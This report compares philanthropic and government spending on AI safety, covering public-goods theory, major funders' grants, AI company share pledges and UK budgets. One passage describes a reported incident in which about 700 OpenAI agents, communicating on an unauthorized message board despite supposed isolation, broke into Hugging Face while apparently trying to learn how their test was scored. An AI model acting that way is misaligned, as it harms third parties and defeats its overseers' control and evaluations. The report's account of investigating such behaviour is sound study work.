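# Who pays for AI safety: philanthropic and government spending compared

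## Which AI safety work is a public good

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. The work includes alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), tests of what a model can do, technical standards, policy analysis, and the training of specialists, but not general AI research.

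Three groups pay for AI safety work. Philanthropists, meaning wealthy individuals and the foundations they endow, give grants to universities, nonprofits and individual researchers. Governments fund academic research and run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and test the models they sell. This report compares philanthropic and government spending, and covers company spending only where it changes that comparison.

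Companies have commercial reasons to do some AI safety work without outside funding. The argument for asking donors and taxpayers to pay applies to the rest, much of which is a public good.

### Two properties

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that people who have not paid cannot be prevented from using it. A street lamp is both, because it lights the pavement as well for ten people as for one, and a householder who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from using the light. Neighbours who use the light without helping to pay for it are free riding, and if every household waits for another to buy the lamp, nobody will buy it.

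A loaf of bread has neither property, so it is a private good. Eating it uses it up, and the baker can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay. A subscription journal is a club good because any number of people can read the same article, but the publisher can lock out non-subscribers.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the concept of a global public good fits AI. Its most useful distinction is between safety itself and the means of producing it. A low risk of catastrophe is fully a public good, like a stable climate. Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are rival and excludable, since a processor running one experiment cannot run another at the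 same time. Blomquist and colleagues note that the knowledge these resources produce often has the character of a public good. Funders therefore buy private goods to produce a public one, so it makes sense to classify safety work by what it produces.

### Sorting the work

| Output | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the producer shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | No | No | Public |
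| Open evaluation methods | No | No | Public |
| Technical standards | No | Only by charging for the text | Mostly public |
| Incident data | No | Yes, until someone publishes them | Public once published |
| Trained civil servants | Yes, their hours are finite | Yes | Private input to a public good |
| Reliability of a company's own product | Partly | Yes | Mostly private |
| Safety research kept inside a company | No | Yes | Club |
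| Findings of classified government tests | No | Yes | Club, with public side benefits |

A developer in another country can use a published alignment technique the day it appears, and the researchers cannot charge for it. The same is true of open tests and evaluation tools, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that, unlike clean air, these need people to maintain them. Users soon learn little about newer models from a test that nobody updates, so the costs continue after publication.

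Incident data become a public good only if somebody collects and releases them. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks what AI developers disclose, found that the public now has more information than ever on how people use AI, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. A ministry controls its civil servants' time and can use each hour for only one task, but the regulation or emergency plan they write protects everyone in the country.

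The capacity to respond to emergencies when prevention fails is also a public good. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this capacity benefits many parties a little, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development or pay for standby staff.

Companies have private reasons to fund more of the safety work in the table than it may appear. A bank will not buy a chatbot that invents account balances, so the seller has a strong incentive to fix that fault and can recover the cost in the price. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to study these incentives when one provider of a large language model supplies several competing firms. In the model, competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little,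 because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for everyone else in the supply chain. The result is theoretical, but it challenges the assumption that the market always neglects safety.

Markets deal poorly with harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, which doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The report also notes that companies have less incentive to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

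Companies also give away some of their safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. The companies' published work is a public good that neither donors nor taxpayers paid for. But the companies chose the topics, so outside money probably adds most on topics they have little reason to study.

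### Mixed cases

A safety technique that a company keeps to itself is non-rival, since a competitor could use it without taking anything away, but it is also excludable, which makes it a club good with one member. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists commercial motives for secrecy: a reputation as the only safe developer, a more useful product, and a head start if regulation tightens. It also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The evidence is thin, mostly press reports and conversations with current and former staff, and the essay attributes most unpublished work to ordinary causes such as lack of time. When work goes unpublished for any reason, other teams repeat it or train stronger models without the technique.

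Some companies share safety information with one another but not with the public. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on flaws in their models, on attackers, and on dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The public is excluded because some of the information, such as a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, helps attackers as much as defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to circulate resources that are too sensitive for public release. The forum also intends to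 admit other leading developers, but the information would still be closed to the public.

Classified government tests are also only partly a public good. The government can withhold the findings, so a rival developer whose model has the same flaw may never hear of it. But if the tested model's developer fixes the flaw, everyone an attacker could have harmed is safer, including people in countries that paid nothing for the test. Similarly, the private briefings some developers give government agencies about new capabilities or early internal test results keep information from others but can still protect them. Spending on secret tests therefore produces less shared knowledge than spending on open methods, though it may provide as much protection.

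### Across borders and generations

Most public goods are local. A street lamp, for example, serves one street, so the people who benefit can meet and agree to split the bill. The benefits of AI safety work cross borders, because a model built in one country can be running in a hundred others within hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere, so even competing companies and nations gain from sharing some safety research.

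The benefits also reach people who do not exist yet. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and argues that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in such a risk has enormous expected value. If some AI risks are existential, most of the people who gain from reducing them cannot pay or vote today. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, makes the same case for biological catastrophes, but notes that economists disagree on whether a good must benefit later generations to count as a global public good.

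Whether the work is a public good does not depend on how much weight future people should have, which is a moral question. Even if a funder gives them none, the good still benefits about eight billion living people. The argument from generations also does not cover every AI harm, because fraud and network break-ins mostly hurt people now.

### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

How much good an extra contribution does depends on how contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways they can combine. Suppose three countries put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort.

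With a total-effort good, everyone receives the sum, 9, and one more unit from any country makes it 10. Vaccination is roughly like this, since each additional person vaccinated lowers everyone's chance of infection. Blomquist and colleagues count shared standards for safety assessment as a total-effort good. They compare these standards to the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both the countries that made the chemicals and the countries that bought them to take part.

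With a best-shot good, everyone receives the largest single contribution, 5, and an extra unit from the smallest contributor changes nothing. Johnson's example is a new antibiotic, for which it may be better to pool the money in the country with the best chance of finding one. The AI counterpart is a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Once one team has a working method, every developer could adopt it.

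With a weakest-link good, everyone receives the level of the smallest contribution, so only the country contributing least can raise that level alone. If every country but one screens mail orders for DNA, someone who wants to build a biological weapon can order from the one that does not. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy advanced systems. Companies depend on one another in the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a single careless developer could devastate the whole industry by causing an accident that destroys public trust.

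A funder's best choice can depend on whether the danger from AI comes only from the developer that wins the race or from all the competitors, and nobody knows which pattern dominates. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between two developers and finds that the right subsidy depends on this pattern and on how much performance a developer gives up to be safe. When that loss is large, subsidizing only the more capable developer works best, and when it is larger still, the best policy is no subsidy.

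In theory, people are most tempted to free ride on best-shot goods, where everyone can wait for the likeliest provider, and least tempted on weakest-link goods, where anyone who shirks also reduces their own benefit. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this.

Weakest-link goods can still fail when contributors don't trust each other. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe a game in which each of eight players picks a number from 1 to 7 and everyone's payoff rises with the lowest number in the group. If all pick 7, each receives 130. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 receives only 10, but a player who picks 1 is guaranteed 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2. Even a small doubt about each of the other players can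 make 1 the better choice. Choosing 2 yields 80 if nobody picks 1 and 60 if anybody does. If each of the seven others has a 10 percent chance of picking 1, the chance that none of them does is about 48 percent, so choosing 2 yields slightly less than 70 on average.

Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players move in turn, so later players could see what they had to match. This probably explains much of the difference. For AI rules that every country must keep, seeing what others are doing may therefore matter as much as money. Mengesha proposes a registry along these lines, in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance their plans for specified emergencies.

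Money matters most where the weakest contributor cannot afford to do better. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help from others. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that the global benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, yet the effort nearly failed because the financing was so hard to arrange.

### What the label captures and what it obscures

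Blomquist and colleagues see advantages in calling AI safety a global public good. Markets, and governments acting alone, are likely to provide too little of such a good, so the label supports public investment and international coordination. It also draws attention to existing institutions for climate and health. And it allows for what economists call a privileged group, meaning actors with so much at stake that they will pay for a good whatever others do. For example, a government that leads in AI might set and enforce safety standards purely in its own interest and also protect other countries.

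They also think the label can mislead. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies might even invest less in research if they expect to pay for it and then have to share the results.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Better methods for seeing how a model works internally can improve oversight, but they can also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. Governments in strategic competition may then refuse to share these methods, and companies can present ordinary product research as safety research. This overlap also makes AI safety spending harder to add up, because the line between safety and capabilities research is partly a matter of judgment. Incident-response protocols and tools for detecting harmful content are clearly safety work, but reliability improvements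 and much alignment research are harder to classify.

The label "public good" also obscures inequality between countries. Few countries build advanced AI, but an accident would affect many, and poorer countries may see uniform safety requirements as slowing their development. The paper offers a research agenda rather than policy recommendations, and it does not measure how often any of these problems occurs.

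The term "public good" has a longer history in global health than in AI safety. Smith and MacKellar (2007) warned in *Global public goods and the global health agenda* that advocates were applying it to almost anything that promoted development. They wrote that the whole purpose of using the term was to bring in additional resources from new sources, and that it was not clear any had come.

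## Counting what philanthropists spend

Nobody keeps official statistics on philanthropic spending on AI safety. Estimates rely on what donors and recipients choose to publish, and those records sometimes differ by tens of millions of dollars. Even so, it is clear that Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money in 2025 and that several other funders expanded quickly in 2026. Donors may later give a much larger sum, now held as shares in AI companies, but almost none of it is reserved for safety.

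### Where the figures come from

A count of philanthropic spending usually starts with funders' own lists of grants. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, publishes a list for each of its funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a small grantmaking platform, used these lists to count Coefficient's 2025 grants. It found 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, for a total of $409 million. Some of the $85.0 million may have gone to risks other than AI, since the second fund also covers those.

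The lists also omit three large grants that Coefficient announced or described in 2026: $160 million to an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Totals for past years can also change. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

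Funders' letters and posts give totals that the lists lack, but usually with less detail. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50 percent (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*). That sum covers about a dozen causes, including global health, so it is only an upper limit on Coefficient's AI safety funding. In September 2026 Coefficient said that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new specialists. This is more than its main AI fund's list shows for the year. Unlisted grants or timing could explain the gap. A commitment is money promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money paid out in a given year, and funders rarely say which they are counting.

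Recipients publish figures too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, with the month and nearly always the amount. Coefficient gave it $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers and $22.7 million in October for general support. The list also includes donations that arrived indirectly. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025 through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. A count of the grants made by Tallinn's better-known fund would probably miss it. Another donor's $200,000 reached Epoch through Manifund, so a careless count could include it twice.

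Few recipients report exactly how much each funder gave. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, but not what each of them promised, so an outsider cannot tell how much to count toward each funder's total. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, but these appear long after the grants are paid.

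Announcements are the weakest evidence of spending. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund could find no sign of that spending, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

### From early donors to a funded field

The first donors were mostly individuals who gave modest sums. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists dated AI safety grants going back to 2007. Tallinn, an engineer who made a fortune helping to build Skype, was an early supporter. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which passed much of it on to researchers. People in the field call an intermediary that does this a regrantor.

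Open Philanthropy brought professional staff and much more money. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, started in 2011. On the website of Stanford PACS, a center that studies philanthropy, Tuna explains that the couple decided against hiring their own foundation staff because they wanted to build research that other donors could also use. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

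Two smaller funds also made grants. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and made more than 820 grants, many of them to individuals, worth just under $35 million in total before it closed in August 2026. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund opened in 2019.

The field then gained a second very large donor and lost it within a year. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI among its main interests. In November FTX, the exchange behind his fortune, went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, and some promised grants went unpaid. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

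Bankman-Fried had been a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to the causes where it does the most good. Many AI safety donors come from this movement. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). AI safety still relies heavily on Coefficient, whose public grants in 2025 were nearly seven times those of the next largest funder.

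After the collapse, Open Philanthropy was again by far the most important institution in the field, though the sums were small by today's standards. Its AI safety grants in 2023 are commonly estimated at roughly $46 million, but the number is hard to verify. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, for instance, lists 46 million for 2023 but labels it as funding raised. The total also depends noticeably on which recipients are counted as doing safety work, since Epoch AI alone received $7.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, about 15 percent of the estimate. If $46 million is about right, the funder's AI safety grants grew seven- to ninefold from 2023 to 2025, depending on whether the 2025 figure includes the catastrophic-risks fund.

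### Who gives, and how they choose

The table lists the larger funders, mostly using Manifund's figures. The 2026 column mixes plans, estimates and approved recommendations, and some of the money passes through more than one of these funders.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook), plus other donors | $409m | $1bn for all catastrophic risks | Mostly staff research |
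| OpenAI Foundation | Stake in OpenAI | None | About $250m (estimate) | Staff, with no open applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m (earlier target) | Staff research |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30m | Up to $100m for all its causes | Mostly staff research |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not published | About $100m (fundraising target) | Staff, with no open applications |
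| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m | Panels of recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Not yet open | About $45m (first round) | Panel of evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15m | $25m to $40m (estimates) | One manager |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | $10m | About $20m (estimate) | Calls for research proposals |

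**Coefficient Giving** pays for technical research, computer security, policy work and training. Its staff find most grants themselves, but it takes applications for particular programs. Of the 119 people who work on its grants, 43 are on AI teams. In September 2026 it invited founders to propose new AI safety organizations, offering from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organization ready to expand. The average grant on the main AI fund's list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first part of 2026.

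Coefficient has allocated $1 billion for 2026 to catastrophic risks of all kinds, including pandemics, so AI safety will get less than that. By mid-October, the public lists of its two funds showed $287 million in grants for the year. Three large grants missing from those lists bring the total to about $527 million if counted at full value. Moskovitz and Tuna remain the main donors, but others gave over $200 million of the money Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

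At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) evaluate applicants first. Each estimates how much good a grant to each applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as the grant grows. Software uses these estimates to direct each successive dollar to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks it would do the most good. The donors decide how much influence each recommender has and make the final choice. This approach lets people who disagree back different projects, whereas a committee might settle on projects nobody objects to.

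The results can be hard to predict. For 2026 the fund split its main round into three tracks and expected the one called Freedom to distribute $2 million to $4 million. It distributed $31.2 million, about half of the round. In all, the fund recommended $63.1 million for 115 grants, up from $34.3 million for 88 grants the year before. Tallinn's own priorities include both constructive uses of AI and limits on its development, such as liability laws and off-switches. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications that evaluators recommended never received money through it.

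Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a similar method but aims to hold a funding round every month. Fifteen evaluators have agreed to take part, and the platform charges a 5 percent fee on top of each grant. Tallinn and Moskovitz back both programs, so Lightcone Commons adds more variety in how grants are judged than in who funds them.

**Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis** all look for projects themselves and seldom or never fund unsolicited proposals. Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. Its target of $200 million for 2026 comes from a hiring page it later took down, and more recently it has said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, and the welfare of those systems. Its $100 million ceiling for 2026 also covers animal welfare and other causes outside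 AI.

Astralis concentrates on Europe and on international cooperation in Asia, including China. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, so it depends less than most funders on how well the industry does. The $100 million in the table is what it hoped to "mobilize" during 2026, and it had received more than $60 million by August. Its grants in 2026 may well total less than $100 million, since that is its goal for grants in 2027.

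**Schmidt Sciences**, like a government research funder, publishes calls for academics to propose projects on a scientific topic, then selects which to fund. In 2025 it awarded just over $10 million to 27 projects. It ran three calls on AI safety in 2026 but had not announced any winners by November 1.

Smaller regrantors mostly fund people and projects that are too new or too small for the large funders. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, began making grants at scale in 2026. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, with decisions in about five days, and 95 career grants averaging about $59,000. Coefficient provides some of BlueDot's funding. Manifund asks applicants to post their proposals publicly and lets individual regrantors decide what to fund. About $7 million had passed through it in 2026 by November 1. In September 2026, the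 German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

Acceptance rates for these small grants vary widely. In past rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast-grant program approved more than 95 percent of the applications that reached evaluation. When grantmaking.ai, a new initiative, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, but there wasn't enough money to fund them all.

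### The OpenAI Foundation's announcements and payments

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially much larger than any of these. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and owns 26 percent of the company, a stake that Olson (2026) valued at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Its main programs cover medical research, support for communities and "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defense, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Some of this work falls outside AI safety in the sense used here.

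By late September 2026 the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all programs. It had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. So recipients had received about a quarter of the announced sum. The foundation's goal of $1 billion within a year is for approved agreements, so it could meet the goal with much of the money still unpaid.

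The figures for AI safety are less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list. Manifund extrapolated its estimate of $250 million for 2026 from that statement. The foundation has no application process for safety work and has publicly named only three members of its AI resilience team, although it is hiring more. Until it publishes its grants, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $200 million already paid has gone to AI safety.

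### Following one grant

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems even if they try to evade that control, is an example of how a donor's fortune can fund AI safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna put part of the wealth from his Facebook shares into Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff looked for promising organizations, and grants they recommended helped Redwood get started and hire researchers.

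In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood was one of the two main outside organizations OpenAI chose to investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links Redwood's part in the investigation to a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That grant may overlap with the $70 million over two years that Coefficient has described elsewhere.

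METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also investigated the attack and published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

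The general support that built Redwood mattered here because nobody could have written a grant proposal for this investigation in advance. Donors had paid for a group of specialists, who were available when OpenAI needed them. Nobody can put a price on the result, because the grants also paid for Redwood's other research and OpenAI might have found different investigators if Redwood had not existed.

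### Money from AI company shares

Moskovitz made his fortune from social media, but the next large donors will probably be people who own shares in AI companies. Until recently, most of them could not easily sell their shares. That began to change in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the stock market. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Three pools of Anthropic shares are now intended for donation.

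Anthropic controls the largest fund already in place. It announced this Public Benefit Fund in October (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026) and has since contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. Those shares were worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make its first addition at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start distributing money.

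A second pool comes from Anthropic employees, about half of whom take part in a program that matches the shares they donate to charity. The company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every one that a newer employee gives. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. For the match to be that large, roughly two thirds of the pledged shares would have to qualify for the higher rate. Other shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares dilute their own.

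Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. Pollard valued that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had used the last private price. The increase of about $32 billion comes entirely from the higher share price. This pledge is also the least certain of the three. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the company's filing with regulators describes the pledges as statements of intent with no legal force. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

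Even the firmer pledges will take time to reach charities. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some donated shares will go into donor-advised funds, which have no legal duty to pay out each year. The company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match together amount to about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion, four times what Coefficient's public lists show for AI safety in all of 2025.

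Anthropic has not earmarked any of its fund for AI safety. It says its safety research will stay inside the company because the research has commercial as well as public value. Its one detailed example of what the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the company had said little about which organizations or issues it would support, beyond ruling out lobbying and political donations. The founders have not reserved a share of their pledge for safety either. Individual employees may have made their own plans, but there is no public figure for these.

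Gifts so far suggest that much of the wealth from AI companies will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on AI and the labor market, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. Its closest contribution to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, not charity. A group of AI workers also gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals after hearing a podcast (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*).

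Berger has estimated that AI wealth could soon add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. A separate estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe came to at least $37 billion. The two estimates only weakly support each other, since both depend on the value of the same few companies. Berger's figure assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and it covers every cause the new donors might choose. For scale, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

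How much AI safety would gain from this depends almost entirely on the share donors choose to give it. One percent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, enough to match Coefficient's public AI safety grants in 2025, and five percent would be $2 billion.

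## Counting what governments spend

Governments publish budgets, so their AI safety spending should be easier to count than that of donors, who can keep their grants private. But a sum in a headline may be a proposal, a total for several years, or money for AI in general. The UK plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute, plus a share of £120 million promised in October 2026. The US gives its much smaller counterpart up to $10 million a year.

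### From promise to payment

The US Congress permits spending and provides the money in separate laws. An authorization permits an agency to spend up to a certain sum on a task. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year, which begins on October 1. Appropriators can provide less than the authorized sum, or nothing. When Congress misses the October deadline, as it often does, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding, so an increase can arrive months late. An appropriation may also be only a ceiling, so an agency given "up to" $10 million may spend less.

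In the UK, the Treasury sets budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, and the annual Budget can add to them. Departments then divide their money among programs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the AI Security Institute, published its research plans to 2030 in October 2025. DSIT (2025) warned that the figures were a guide and might not match its final spending, because it may carry money into another year or move it between programs. An exact count is therefore possible only once the department publishes its accounts.

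Ministers often announce the same money more than once. The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's plans, published a few months later, included the same £240 million as £60 million a year for four years. On October 24, 2026, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million, and four days later the Chancellor included it in the Budget. Adding up all four announcements would give £720 million, twice what the government had promised.

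A spending total is also hard to use without the period it covers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs, but no time period for the institute's £120 million.

Governments also provide support in kind. The AI Security Institute has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too. Adding the computers' full cost to the institute's budget would make that budget look more than twenty times larger than it is. The same caution applies to in-kind gifts from companies, such as the credits for using AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to a new British biosecurity laboratory.

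### The UK's AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The government said at the time that it would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. The £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review therefore partly fulfilled that earlier commitment. The institute took its present name in February 2025.

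DSIT budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, and £60 million for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations". The drop to £60 million is a 9 percent cut in cash terms, and it is followed by three years with no increase for inflation. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in the last of the four years will buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first.

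The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, without mentioning the lower figure. It may be repeating its 2025–26 budget. The difference is small, but multiplying £66 million by four overstates the original plan by £24 million.

The £120 million announced in October 2026 comes on top of this. How much it adds each year depends on the period it covers:

| Period covered by the £120m | Extra per year | Institute's annual budget |
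|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £180m |
| Three years, April 2027 to March 2030 | £40m | £100m |
| Four years, April 2026 to March 2030 | £30m | £90m |

The funding seems most likely to cover three years, because DSIT's research plans end in March 2030 and the 2026–27 financial year was more than half over when the Treasury made its announcement. The figure of £100 million a year is therefore an estimate based on these dates. Even if it were spread over four years, the funding would raise the institute's annual budget by half.

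This money pays for a government research organization with more than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. These staff test leading models before and after release, including for their ability to help with cyberattacks, conduct AI research on their own, and evade human control. They also study how to make models behave as intended. Policy and operations staff pass the results to ministers and allied governments.

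Some of the institute's work is a public good, since anyone can use and adapt many of its testing tools, such as the Inspect framework. Its private work with companies is harder for outsiders to value. Developers give the institute early access to their models and some insight into how they build them, and the institute can influence their safety decisions before release.

The institute also says that it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in research grants. Other funders may supply part of the money an agency mobilizes, as they do in the institute's Alignment Project. A total that included both the whole £15 million and those funders' own grants would count some money twice.

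### What was in the £700 million Budget package

The institute's new money was a small part of a larger announcement. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Chancellor, John Healey, had announced more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The main spending items Koopman listed vary a good deal in how closely they fit the definition of AI safety spending used here.

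| Budget line | Sum | Is it AI safety spending? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Yes |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Yes |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Partly |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Partly |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Partly, but mostly biosecurity |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | No, general security |
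| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | No, investment in companies |

The National Agentic Security Unit is the clearest addition to the government's safety work outside the institute. Its task is to detect AI agents operating outside their intended controls and respond when they cause an incident. Adding its funding to the institute's £120 million brings the strict total to £160 million, less than a quarter of the package.

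The two programs for defending computer networks are harder to classify. The vulnerability center will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defenses. Both should reduce the damage from AI-assisted attacks, but they would also help against ordinary criminals, and the government might have paid for some of this work even without advanced AI. Including them in full raises the total to £290 million. The number of years the funding covers is not known, so none of these lines can be converted to annual spending.

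### The US center's $10 million

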